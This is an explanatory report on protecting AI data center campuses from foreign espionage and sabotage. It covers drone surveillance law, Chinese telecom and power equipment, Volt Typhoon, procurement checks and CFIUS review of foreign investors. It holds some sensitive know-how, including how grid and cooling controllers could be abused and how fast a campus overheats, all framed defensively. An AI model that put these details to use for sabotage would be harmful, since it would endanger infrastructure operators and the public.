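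In August 2023, a sergeant major at Camp Grayling, a National Guard base in Michigan, found five Chinese students from the University of Michigan near military vehicles around midnight, during an exercise that included Taiwanese troops. The students said they had come to watch a meteor shower. In October 2024, prosecutors charged them with conspiracy, lying to investigators and destroying records because they had allegedly agreed to clear photos from their phones. None of the charges was for espionage. By then the students had graduated, and they weren't in custody. Deleting photos is suspicious, but students who weren't spying might also do it out of fear.

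The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Chinese nationals had entered US bases and other sensitive sites without permission as many as 100 times in recent years. Officials suspected that some were testing security. Others had apparently followed a map app to a McDonald's on a base. The figure came from unnamed officials and includes both groups, so nobody can tell from it how many were spies. In September 2026 federal prosecutors accused a Chinese tourist of filming NASA facilities with a drone, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Chinese tourist charged after allegedly flying drone in restricted airspace* (2026).

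Most of these charges would not apply at a private AI campus. Shi's charges depended on a law about defense installations, and Zhou's on restricted military airspace. Photographing a private campus from the road or from a legal drone flight is generally lawful unless the campus does classified defense work or has its own flight restriction.

### What an operator may do about a drone

A data center operator may watch for drones, keep records, call the police and hide what it doesn't want seen. It may not shoot a drone down, because federal law treats drones as aircraft, and destroying one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Jamming a drone's signal is illegal under communications law, and taking over its controls may also violate computer crime law.

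The law also limits how a site can detect drones. In 2020 four federal agencies advised that cameras, radar and microphones are less likely to break surveillance laws than equipment that intercepts the signals between drone and pilot. Radar that transmits may need a license. The easiest legal tool is Remote ID, a signal that most drones must broadcast and that anyone nearby can receive on a phone. It gives the drone's serial number and position, and the location of the pilot or the takeoff point. Only the authorities can match the serial number to a registered owner.

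The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, lets trained state and local officers detect drones and, in some cases, disable or seize them, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. The implementing rule took effect on July 1, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that officers who want to bring drones down must train in person with the FBI, give 30 days' notice of an operation and submit a plan seven days ahead. Police therefore probably can't jam a drone on the night it is reported, but they could plan an operation against one that keeps coming back. The act does not give private guards these powers.

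An operator that flies its own drones for patrols or inspections should also check who made them. A drone that films a campus's roofs every night could send the pictures, or its flight logs, to the manufacturer. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models for sale in the United States, with some exemptions that run until January 1, 2027. Models it had already approved remain legal, including those of DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market. A separate law restricts the use of federal money for Chinese drones.

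### Flight restrictions over private sites

Today a private company needs a government sponsor to get a drone restriction over its site, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Congress ordered the FAA in 2016 to let owners apply directly, and the agency proposed a rule in May 2026. Comments closed on August 5 (Dockrell, 2026, *9,000 New Drone Restrictions?*), and the FAA had apparently not issued a final rule by early December.

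The proposed criteria for data centers mainly concern disruption. One covers a site whose failure would have debilitating effects on several other sectors, and another covers shared sites with peak traffic of at least one terabit per second. A campus that answers requests for hospitals and banks might qualify under the first. A campus that only trains models would have a harder time qualifying, since nobody outside depends on it from hour to hour. It might qualify through its power supply instead, because the rule would cover power plants of 500 megawatts or more and substations of 500 kilovolts, or 345 kilovolts in most of Texas. The restriction might then protect only the plant or substation, however.

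Even a successful applicant would get limited protection. The restricted zone would generally reach up to 400 feet and stay inside the property line, according to sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026), so Simon's flight from the backyard across the street could still be legal. Licensed commercial pilots could also cross the zone if they notified the site, broadcast Remote ID and didn't linger. A stricter version would require permission for each flight, but a private campus would normally need the endorsement of a security agency or the Defense Department to get one. The FAA acknowledges that neither version would necessarily deter someone with malicious intent. The main benefit is that law-abiding pilots would stay out, so the remaining flights would deserve more attention.

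Critics think the proposal could restrict too much. In *Restrictions on Unmanned Aircraft Flight Restrictions*, the Foundation for American Innovation objects that eligibility in seven of the 16 sectors is open-ended or undefined. The civil liberties groups ACLU, CDT, EFF and EPIC also warn against overbroad limits in their *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union, Center for Democracy and Technology* (2026). The footage from Southaven and Vineland is good evidence for their side because it revealed unpermitted generators that fences and trees had hidden.

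### One unexplained flight

Most unexplained flights are probably innocent. Authorities seized more than 500 drones in the first weeks of the 2026 World Cup, and Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) describes one pilot facing charges who was trying to film a church. A single flight over a campus calls for a short routine:

1. Film the drone and write down the time, height, direction and anything it carries. Save the Remote ID data.
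2. If it carries a package, hovers over a substation or endangers people, clear the area and call the police at once.
3. If the pilot is in view, send one guard to ask politely what the flight is for. On campus land the guard can tell the pilot to leave. On a public road or a neighbor's land, the guard can only ask.
4. Ask contractors, the power company and the local news whether the flight was theirs.
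5. List what was in the open at that hour, such as chip deliveries or unlocked cable vaults, and check the roofs and the Wi-Fi logs.
6. Report anything still unexplained to the local police and the FAA, and keep the file.

If the drone comes down on campus, nobody should open it or look at its memory card, because it could be dangerous and may be needed as evidence. In Shi's case, the main evidence came from the abandoned drone. Guards also shouldn't all rush out, because the flight may be a test of how they respond.

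### A pattern of flights

Two flights that share a launch point, route or target should be treated as possible reconnaissance. Each sign in the table has innocent explanations, so several together are much stronger evidence than one.

| Sign | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same route on different dates | Somebody may be tracking changes | Construction survey, or market research like that of SynMax |
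| Hovering over guard posts, cable entries or docks | The pilot wants detail on weak points | Inspection by a contractor |
| Flights that match deliveries or shift changes | The pilot may know the schedule | Coincidence, if there are only a few flights |
| No Remote ID | The pilot may be hiding | Faulty drone, or a hobby model under 250 grams |
| Pilot leaves when a guard approaches | The pilot may fear identification | Embarrassment, or fear of a fine |

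The operator should then compare the flights with its own calendar and ask nearby plants, utilities and bases whether they have seen the same drone. It should send the file to the local FBI office and ask the police whether they can run an authorized operation. In the meantime, it can vary patrol times and move deliveries under a roof. The log will also be useful later, because the FAA's proposal would require applicants to describe existing drone activity over their site, and the agency would consider what they have already done to protect themselves.

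The pilot's nationality belongs in the file if the police establish it, but guards shouldn't guess it from a face or a name. Suppose one unexplained flight in a thousand is foreign reconnaissance, and Chinese pilots are twenty times as common among those flights as among the rest. Even with these invented numbers, which favor suspicion, a flight by a Chinese pilot would have only a 2 percent chance of being reconnaissance. A rule based on nationality would also miss a local person paid by a foreign intelligence service. The brand of drone is even weaker evidence, since so many hobbyists fly Chinese models.

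In the worked example, the LLC could fly a drone above its own parcel today, and the FAA's proposal wouldn't change that, because the parcel is half a mile outside the fence. But if Remote ID repeatedly placed the pilot on the parcel, the developer would know for the first time that someone was there and had a tool for collecting information, and could give the FBI a much stronger report than one based on the ownership chain alone. Drone sightings would not strengthen the case against the parcel's owners unless the drone could be traced to the parcel.

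## Adversary-made telecom and power equipment

Equipment installed by the operator, its phone company or its utility can stay in place for decades, and the maker often keeps a connection to it for updates and repairs, whereas a drone pilot has to come back for each new picture of a site. Chinese telecom equipment near a sensitive site is mainly an espionage risk, because calls and data pass through it. Power and cooling equipment handles little data worth stealing, so the main fear is that someone could switch it off.

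### Huawei and ZTE on rural towers

Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of phone network equipment, sold equipment at low prices to small American carriers, some of which serve the plains where the Air Force keeps its nuclear missiles. In July 2022 CNN reported that an FBI investigation dating back at least to the Obama administration had examined Huawei equipment on cell towers near Midwestern bases. The FBI concluded that the equipment could capture and disrupt highly restricted Defense Department communications, including those of Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. CNN's more than a dozen unnamed sources described what the equipment could do, but their accounts did not show that anyone had intercepted communications.

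One Montana tower with Huawei equipment stands 1,500 feet from a missile silo, according to Wireless Estimator's *FBI found Huawei gear near U.S. military bases and silos*. The FBI also found that Huawei tended to put equipment near bases even where it made no money. That is suspicious, though companies also sell at a loss to win market share.

Huawei told CNN that its equipment can't operate on frequencies allocated to the Defense Department, but CNN's sources disagreed. A cell tower's radio normally has filters that block everything outside the phone bands, which supports Huawei's claim. But a cabinet could hold a second receiver that could only be found by opening it. The FBI hasn't published its evidence. Nuclear experts have questioned what such towers could do to the missiles, according to The War Zone's *Nuclear Experts Question Possible Effects Of Chinese Cell Towers*. Launch crews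 are connected to their silos mainly by buried cable, so a listener would be more likely to pick up the radios of patrols and maintenance convoys than a launch order.

An AI campus has a smaller version of the same problem. Phones encrypt their traffic only as far as the tower. Someone who controlled the tower's equipment could log which phones arrive for each shift and read anything that an app or the carrier hadn't encrypted separately. This wouldn't expose model weights, which don't travel over the phone network. Switching to encrypted messaging apps and replacing texted login codes with physical security keys removes most of what an eavesdropper could use.

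### Ripping it out

A 2019 law, passed before CNN's report, required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse small carriers for removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, a program known as rip-and-replace. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion. The agency could cover only about 39.5 percent of approved costs at first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The agency did so in March 2025 and repaid the loan after a spectrum auction in June 2026.

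Full funding gave most carriers one year, until May 8, 2026, to finish their projects. By June 15 carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects (42 percent) as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Six months earlier they had certified 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the remaining projects got extensions. About 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share in the previous report, and smaller numbers cited labor shortages, weather and permits.

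Carriers write the certificates themselves, and the certificates cover only what was in a network when the carrier applied. The FCC does send inspectors, and in May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 fine against a company that had refused them entry to two premises.

The FCC publishes the carriers' status updates, so the developer in the worked example can check whether a local carrier is in the program and how far along it is. An unfinished project doesn't mean the tower nearest the campus has Huawei equipment, but the developer can ask the carrier whether it does.

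### Chinese carriers and parts inside data centers

The FCC has revoked several Chinese state-owned carriers' permission to provide telecom service in the United States. Some still run points of presence, which are rooms or racks where a carrier connects its network to others, often inside a data center. China Telecom's American arm lists eight, according to TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*.

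A carrier in that position can see the unencrypted part of any traffic it handles. It can also announce that it has the best route to a destination, and other networks may then send it traffic it should never have received. Encryption protects the content in both cases.

On April 30, 2026, the FCC voted to propose a ban on connecting with such carriers. The ban would also cover the data centers, gateways and points of presence they operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026). The agency asked whether it has the legal authority to impose the ban and whether it should waive it for particular points of presence, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Publishes Domestic 214 Covered-List-Based Revocation NPRM in Federal Register* (2026). Comments closed in June. The Chinese research institute CAICT expects a significant effect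 on Chinese carriers' international business. Even if the FCC adopts the rule, a Chinese company that isn't a carrier could still rent a rack in a shared building.

Chinese parts are far more common than Chinese carriers in American data centers. Optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light for fiber, connect the servers of an AI cluster. Chinese companies shipped about two thirds of the world's supply in 2025 (Kwon (2026), *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*). In August 2026 four people told Reuters that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese models, to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting data centers (Reuters (2026), *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices*). The Commerce Department had already shelved its own restriction after the trade truce with China (Reuters, *Trump administration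 plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices*). The FCC left transceivers out of the new equipment rules it finished in September (Lee and Cheng (2026), *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). A House clause on components in data centers on military land wouldn't cover a campus on private land.

Stealing model weights through a compromised transceiver would be difficult. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, could pass through an 800-gigabit transceiver in ten seconds, but the transceiver has almost no memory and no outside connection of its own, so it would have to insert the data into other traffic leaving the building. A module that fails on command is the more plausible danger. Thousands of identical modules could fail together, so the operator should buy from more than one maker.

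### How someone reaches a transformer or a chiller

Hackers can target the electronics attached to a large transformer, but not its steel core, copper windings or tank of oil. Other power equipment needs electronics to work at all.

| Equipment | What someone could reach from outside | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Temperature monitors, fan and pump controls, the switch that adjusts voltage | Stop the cooling, hide an alarm, push the voltage up or down |
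| Inverter (turns direct current from batteries or solar panels into alternating current) | The built-in controller, which usually has a maintenance link | Shut it down or disturb the voltage |
| Battery | The management system that monitors cells and disconnects them | Disconnect it at the moment the site needs it, or weaken the protection against overheating |
| Cooling controller | The building's management network or the vendor's service link | Stop pumps and chillers, report false temperatures |

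Inverter makers build in remote access to send updates and diagnose faults. Utilities usually install firewalls to block direct communication with China, according to Reuters. An intruder can use the same remote access with a stolen password, or enter the operator's office network and move from there to the controllers. Firmware, the software stored in a device, can also carry an instruction to fail on a set date. A firewall won't stop this because the device needs no connection on that date.

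Attackers can do physical damage through controllers alone. WilmerHale recounts that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, and the affected shops had to throw stock away. Heat would build up much faster at an AI campus. Suppose 750 megawatts of computing equipment sheds its heat into a cooling loop that holds 10 million liters of water. If the chillers stop and the pumps keep running, the water warms by about one degree Celsius a minute. The staff then have perhaps ten minutes to notice and reduce the load. If the pumps stop too, liquid-cooled chips slow down or shut off within seconds.

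### Radios in inverters and a transformer at Sandia

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. Over the previous nine months, they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A cellular radio could bypass the operator's firewall because it doesn't use the operator's network. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and couldn't determine how many devices the experts had examined.

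The trade publication pv magazine said it couldn't verify the report, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025). The radios could also have ordinary explanations. Manufacturers often use one circuit board in several models, and a board may carry a cellular chip that only some customers pay to use. But a radio installed for an ordinary reason still gives a hacker a way past the firewall, so a buyer should want it removed.

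The report may matter less than it seemed, because nobody needs a hidden radio to turn off an inverter that has an official remote connection. Deye's 2024 shutdown of inverters is much better evidence because it happened, although a commercial dispute was behind it.

The evidence on transformers is even thinner. In 2019 a Chinese-made transformer weighing about half a million pounds landed in Houston on its way to a federal substation in Colorado. The US government sent it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico instead, a diversion the Wall Street Journal revealed in 2020. Officials have never published what Sandia found. It may have found a threat that they prefer to keep secret, or nothing, so the case shows only that someone in government was worried enough to divert a transformer the substation was waiting for.

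### How much of it is Chinese

Chinese companies dominate the world market for inverters. In *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn*, Xu (2026) links America's growing need for inverters to the AI race. Companies headquartered in the United States made only 7 percent of the inverters shipped in the country in 2020, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Foreign Inverter Ban*. China also makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. The United States imports most of its large transformers, but mainly from South Korea, Mexico and Europe, so a developer has a better chance of avoiding a Chinese transformer than a Chinese battery.

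### What the law now restricts

On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List, the register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The agency generally can't approve new models of listed equipment, so nobody can import or sell them. The government reasoned that foreign firms could turn inverters off remotely or use them to collect data, according to the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

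The FCC's Covered List includes inverters made in any foreign country, Germany as well as China. The list started with named companies such as Huawei and has since grown to include whole categories of foreign-made technology (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026). An exemption depends on a commitment to manufacture in the United States rather than on security, according to Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026). Buyers therefore can't treat the list as a ranking of dangerous products.

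On August 20 the FCC narrowed the Covered List entry to foreign-produced inverters that work in parallel with the utility grid and can take a remote connection, wired or wireless. The FCC (2026) reasoned that other inverters can have only "local impacts". That makes sense for the grid, but at an AI campus a local impact could mean losing power to the chips. A typical data center has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which carries the load from batteries for a few minutes while the generators start. The UPS's inverters feed the servers and usually send nothing back to the grid, so many of them would now fall outside the entry. Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) explains that rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current, would also fall outside it.

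Six days later President Trump signed *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an order that could reach much further. It allows the Energy Department to ban foreign-made grid equipment from suppliers tied to certain countries, currently 24, including China. The list includes transformers, batteries, backup generators, industrial controllers and uninterruptible power supplies that support critical infrastructure, as well as firmware, maintenance services and remote access.

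No transactions are barred yet. The Energy Department must first decide that a transaction poses an undue risk, and its rules are due by about December 24, 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). A similar order in 2020 never took full effect, and President Biden suspended it in 2021. The administration is also considering a ban on Chinese equipment in data centers, according to Martin's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (2026).

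It isn't clear how much of an AI campus the August order would cover. It applies to equipment in substations, control rooms and generating stations on the transmission system, which starts at 69 kilovolts. A gigawatt campus would take its power at a much higher voltage, so the order could cover its substation and any large power plant on site. It probably wouldn't cover the UPS inside a data hall, because it lists UPS systems only among items used in those three places. The order also counts equipment as foreign-produced only if it was not manufactured or assembled in the United States. An inverter assembled in Texas by a Chinese-owned factory would therefore fall outside the order, while a transformer built in China by a European company might not.

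The Texas infrastructure act of 2021 mainly concerns remote access, while the federal order covers any use of the equipment, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026). A Chinese transformer that nobody outside the campus can access might comply with the Texas act and still fall under a federal ban.

*Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback* (Bonner, 2026) reports industry sources' view that the rules should depend on technical risk instead of country of origin. Their case is strong for a transformer with simple local controls, which is about as safe whichever country it comes from. It is weaker for a device that takes regular updates from a Chinese maker, since Chinese law obliges companies to help the state with intelligence work. The maker could tamper with the device on the state's instruction, without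 having to break in as a hacker would.

### Volt Typhoon, with American routers

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group that the company and US agencies exposed in May 2023. In February 2024 the agencies reported that the group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations and kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded with high confidence that it was positioning itself to disrupt equipment, because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. They thought it could, for example, tamper with the cooling of server rooms. China denies involvement.

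The hackers did not need Chinese hardware. They got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and other devices exposed to the internet, stole administrators' passwords, and then used tools already on the victims' computers, which made them hard to spot. They hid where they came from by sending their traffic through hundreds of old routers in American homes and small offices. Most were Cisco and Netgear routers, both American brands, that no longer received security updates. The hackers had access to a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days and looked for information about how it ran its equipment and laid out its grid.

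A campus with no Chinese parts could be open to the same attack. An operator with a limited budget should first separate its power and cooling controls from the office network and replace devices that no longer get updates, and only then consider who made the equipment. These steps also protect against much of what a Chinese manufacturer could do through its own service link.

### A procurement check

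A developer should run the check before it signs the purchase contract, because afterward it has little power to make a supplier answer its questions. WilmerHale advises tracing where the power, cooling, control, security and network systems were designed, built, programmed, updated and serviced. The steps for doing this are listed below in the order a buyer would need them.

1. List everything that contains a controller or a network connection. Leave out cable, busbars and pipes. Include the security cameras, because Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese makers, are on the Covered List for use at critical infrastructure.
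2. For each item, find out who built the hardware, who wrote the firmware and who will service it. These may be three companies in three countries. An American inverter with Chinese firmware deserves more caution than a Chinese steel tank with American controls.
3. Ask for a parts list and a written statement of every way the device can communicate, including radios that are switched off. Suppliers that want an FCC exemption for an inverter already have to disclose their parts and the origin of their firmware, so they can't easily claim that the request is impossible.
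4. Open some of the delivered units and compare them with the parts list. Switch them on in a shielded room and look for radio signals.
5. Connect the equipment to a network that has no route to the internet or to the offices. If the maker has to get in, open the connection for that visit, record it and close it again.
6. Test updates on one unit before installing them on the rest, and keep a copy of the last version that worked.
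7. Buy spares for the parts that take longest to replace, and store them where one fire or one drone can't destroy both.
8. Write into the contract who pays if the government later orders the equipment out.

The fourth step reliably finds a flaw that is in every unit but can easily miss one that is in only a few. If every inverter has a hidden radio, opening one is enough to find it. If only one in a hundred does, opening 50 gives a 39 percent chance of finding at least one, and a 95 percent chance requires opening about 300. A state that wanted to disable a single campus would also need to know which units were going there, so a buyer can make this harder by ordering through a distributor and picking units at random from stock.

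The August order lets the Energy Department impose conditions on equipment that is already installed. Pillsbury advises companies to map the equipment they have and settle in their contracts who bears the risk of replacing it. After the 2020 order, some investors and lenders made developers agree to cover the cost of replacing banned equipment, and Martin writes that such terms remain in many financing documents.

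### Replace it or cut it off

An operator that already has Chinese equipment can either remove it or keep it and cut off all its outside connections. The right choice depends mostly on how long a replacement takes to arrive and which part of the device poses the danger.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for large power transformers in 2025 at 128 weeks, about two and a half years. According to the Department of Energy (2026), an April 2026 presidential determination on grid equipment, including the smaller transformers used in local distribution, found limited domestic capacity, long procurement times and dependence on foreign supply.

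Suppose the one-gigawatt campus takes its power through seven 200-megavolt-ampere transformers, three of them Chinese. At a typical power factor of about 0.95, the campus needs about 1,050 megavolt-amperes at full power. If the operator removed the three Chinese units at once, the remaining four could supply about 760 megawatts. The campus would run about a quarter below capacity until replacements arrived, which might idle 80,000 or more of its chips for two and a half years. A saboteur who destroyed all three transformers would cause roughly the same loss, so removing them before replacements arrived would guarantee the damage the operator was trying to avoid.

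Isolation costs far less in this case. The operator can disconnect the maker's monitoring unit, fit its own temperature sensors, and wire the fans and protective switches to work without a network. This might take a few days per transformer, and the campus would have enough spare capacity to do them one at a time. The operator can also order one or two spare transformers at the same time. A spare is also useful after a fire, a storm or a faulty winding, and it costs very little compared with a gigawatt campus.

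The control boards in batteries and inverters are part of the device, so an operator can't swap out the suspect electronics and keep the rest. Disconnecting the network cable doesn't stop a hidden cellular radio or malicious firmware set to trigger on a certain date. A steel enclosure weakens radio signals, but some still pass through vents and cable openings. Replacements usually arrive much faster than large transformers do. If the equipment keeps the chips running, replacing it in stages is probably worth the money, and the operator can isolate the remaining units in the meantime.

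Until at least January 1, 2029, inverter makers are allowed to send software and firmware updates to models that the FCC approved before the listing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If the FCC doesn't extend that date, operators still using those inverters could stop getting security fixes for them, as happened with the old routers that Volt Typhoon used.

Isolation also has a weakness, because a maker that can't log in remotely has to send a technician, who gets physical access to the equipment. The operator should use a service company it has vetted, escort its staff and check any laptop they plug in.

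The developer in the worked example is in a much better position because it hasn't bought anything yet. It can order transformers from South Korea or Europe now, split the UPS order among three makers so that a bad update can take down only a third of the load, and write the Energy Department's pending rules into its contracts. The developer doesn't control the local utility's substation, so it should ask the utility the same questions about origin and remote access. If the answers are poor, that substation is probably a bigger sabotage risk than the LLC's parcel half a mile away.

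## Foreign investors in the data center operator

A foreign investor in the company that runs an AI campus can ask for floor plans, capacity forecasts and security audits as part of the deal, while a foreign supplier would have to create a hidden way in. The contract may also give the investor a say over budgets and hiring. CFIUS reviews such deals under Part 800 of its rules, which covers stakes in American businesses.

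The land rules apply based on how close a parcel is to a port or a listed installation. Part 800 applies based on what the company does and what the investor gets, so it can cover a campus hundreds of miles from any base.

### What counts as control

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business in any industry. The federal rule, eCFR's *Control*, defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as the operating budget, major contracts, the closing of a facility and the hiring of people with access to sensitive technology. Its examples show that an investor's rights can matter more than the size of its stake.

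| Foreign stake | What comes with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Power to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Vetoes over important matters, such as dismissing senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20 percent | A permanent promise to stay passive, plus standard protections | No |
| 50 percent, split among five investors | An informal arrangement to vote together | Yes |
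| 50 percent, split among five investors | No such arrangement | No |

Standard protections include the power to block a sale of all the company's assets. The last two rows matter for AI campuses because they often raise money from several funds at once. If one foreign government controls two of the funds, CFIUS takes that into account.

### Smaller stakes and the data center company

CFIUS can also review some foreign investments that don't give the investor control, but only in a "TID US business", one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, the investment must give the investor access to nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. Because the rule sets no minimum stake, CFIUS can review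 a 1 percent investment that comes with an observer seat, but not a 9 percent investment that brings only dividends.

A data center company doesn't automatically qualify as a TID business. The only data centers on the infrastructure list are those at the landing points of undersea cables, according to *Appendix A to CFIUS Regulations*, the law firm Vorys' copy of the list from 2020. The list also includes power plants in the bulk-power system, which is the high-voltage grid and the generation that supports it, and batteries connected to that system. A campus operator could therefore qualify because of its power plant rather than its chips.

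ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* (2026) gives companies that produce or develop export-controlled computing hardware or AI systems as an example of TID businesses in the technology category. In an example reproduced by FindLaw, a manufacturer that merely checks whether a controlled component fits its product is not a TID business. By the same logic, a company that only buys and installs Nvidia servers probably wouldn't qualify, but one that designs its own advanced AI chips probably would. The status of model weights is less settled. The Commerce Department put export controls on the most advanced unpublished weights in January 2025, then announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

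Many operators are most likely to qualify as TID businesses because of the data they hold. In another of the rule's examples, a company that stores patients' medical information for a device maker is a TID business, even though it only follows the device maker's instructions. An operator that runs a popular chatbot on its own servers probably holds similar information about more than a million people, the usual threshold. A landlord whose tenants own the servers has a good argument that it holds none. If that argument is right, a foreign fund could take a board seat at the landlord without being subject to CFIUS review, unless the fund's other rights amounted to control.

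### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. The exceptions, set out in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, apply only to TID businesses:

- A foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor, and the investor is acquiring a substantial interest in the business. The thresholds are 49 percent for the government's share of the investor and 25 percent for the investor's share of the business.
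- The business makes or develops a critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor or to certain of the investor's owners.

The parties must file at least 30 days before closing. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

Parties often file voluntarily because CFIUS generally can't reopen a deal it has cleared but can review an unreported one at any time. The short form, a declaration, is free and takes 30 days. But in 2025 CFIUS asked for a full notice after 36 of 140 declarations, according to *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a review of the annual figures by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Parties withdrew and refiled about a quarter of the full notices, which restarts the review period. Either step could delay a deal for a developer that needs the money by a fixed date.

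### Gulf, Japanese and Chinese-linked deals

Several large data center deals since 2024 have involved foreign capital, and they differ in what the investor gets.

In October 2025 a group that included MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, and the American asset manager BlackRock agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Because the group was buying the entire operator, CFIUS would mainly examine how much power MGX has within the group. The same month Mubadala Capital, part of another Abu Dhabi state investor, co-led a $1.38 billion funding round for Crusoe, which builds the campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. For that investment, CFIUS would examine whether Mubadala Capital got a board seat or technical information, which funding announcements rarely disclose.

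SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed in December 2025 to buy DigitalBridge for about $4 billion. DigitalBridge is an American firm whose funds own stakes in data center operators such as Switch and Vantage. Funds run by an American manager have exemptions from CFIUS rules. With a Japanese parent, DigitalBridge would count as a foreign person, and its funds could lose those exemptions for later investments.

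SoftBank and MGX are also among the initial funders of Stargate, the data center venture they announced with OpenAI and Oracle in January 2025. CFIUS's powers are weaker where Stargate builds new campuses instead of buying existing businesses.

Most Chinese-linked investments on the public record were refused. Apart from the order against MineOne, the closest case involves a supplier. In January 2026 President Trump blocked the 2024 purchase of a chip business that makes parts for data center connections. The buyer was HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company, and the price was only $2.9 million.

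CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so most public information about its reviews of these deals comes from the parties. They may disclose a filing, and listed companies often name the approvals a merger needs. Otherwise, unless the president acts, the public sees only totals, such as the 18 notices that investors from the United Arab Emirates filed in 2025 and the 23 from Japan. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a Gulf fund's stake in an operator was cleared with strict conditions, cleared with none, or never reviewed.

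### A faster route for known investors

The administration wants to speed up investment from friendly countries. In 2025 the Treasury started a Known Investor pilot, in which CFIUS collects information about an investor before there is a deal to review. Under President Trump's investment policy, the fast track should include sovereign wealth funds, provided they avoid partnering with US adversaries, according to Pillsbury.

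The proposed entry criteria cover the investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* lists ownership, governance, staff and supply chains among those ties. The criteria don't name eligible countries. They would help Gulf funds that file often but could exclude those with large Chinese holdings. An official expected the fast track to start in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

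Even if CFIUS vetted an investor in advance, it would still need to know what a particular operator holds and what the contract lets the investor see.

### What a mitigation agreement can require

The CFIUS report for 2025 lists the types of condition the committee attached to deals that year. The middle column below applies some of them to an AI campus.

| Condition | What it could mean at an AI campus | What it might miss |
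|---|---|---|
| Proxy holders | Approved people vote the investor's shares on budgets and managers | Private contact between the investor and staff |
| Security officer approved by the government | One person inside the company answers for badges, access logs and breaches | Problems the officer's own employer conceals |
| Approval of visits by foreign nationals | The fund's engineers can't tour the chip halls without permission | Meetings away from the campus |
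| Limits on who may hold certain posts | The investor's nominee can't run the network team | An American employee whom a foreign service has recruited |
| Approved vendors | The operator buys routers and cooling controls only from a list | Flaws in approved products, like those Volt Typhoon exploited |

Agreements can also require separate computer networks, outside audits, notice before data moves to a new location, and approval before the investor raises its stake. The 2025 report names proxy agreements for the first time, which Kirkland & Ellis interprets as a willingness to separate ownership from control rather than prohibit a deal. This could suit a Gulf fund that mainly wants a return, but it would be much less attractive to an investor that wants to learn how to build AI campuses.

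### Who checks the conditions

In 2025 CFIUS cleared 15 of 207 notices, about 7 percent, with mitigation agreements. The share was about 15 percent in 2023 and 8 percent in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), so the decline began before the current administration.

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. At that rate, an average agreement would get a visit about once every six years, and an AI campus might replace most of its chips between visits. Agencies can visit the riskiest companies more often, and they rely on company reports, outside auditors and remote checks as well. The drop in visits may be temporary. Lapses in government funding suspended deadlines in CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total, and Kirkland & Ellis thinks these lapses explain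 the decline better than a change of policy.

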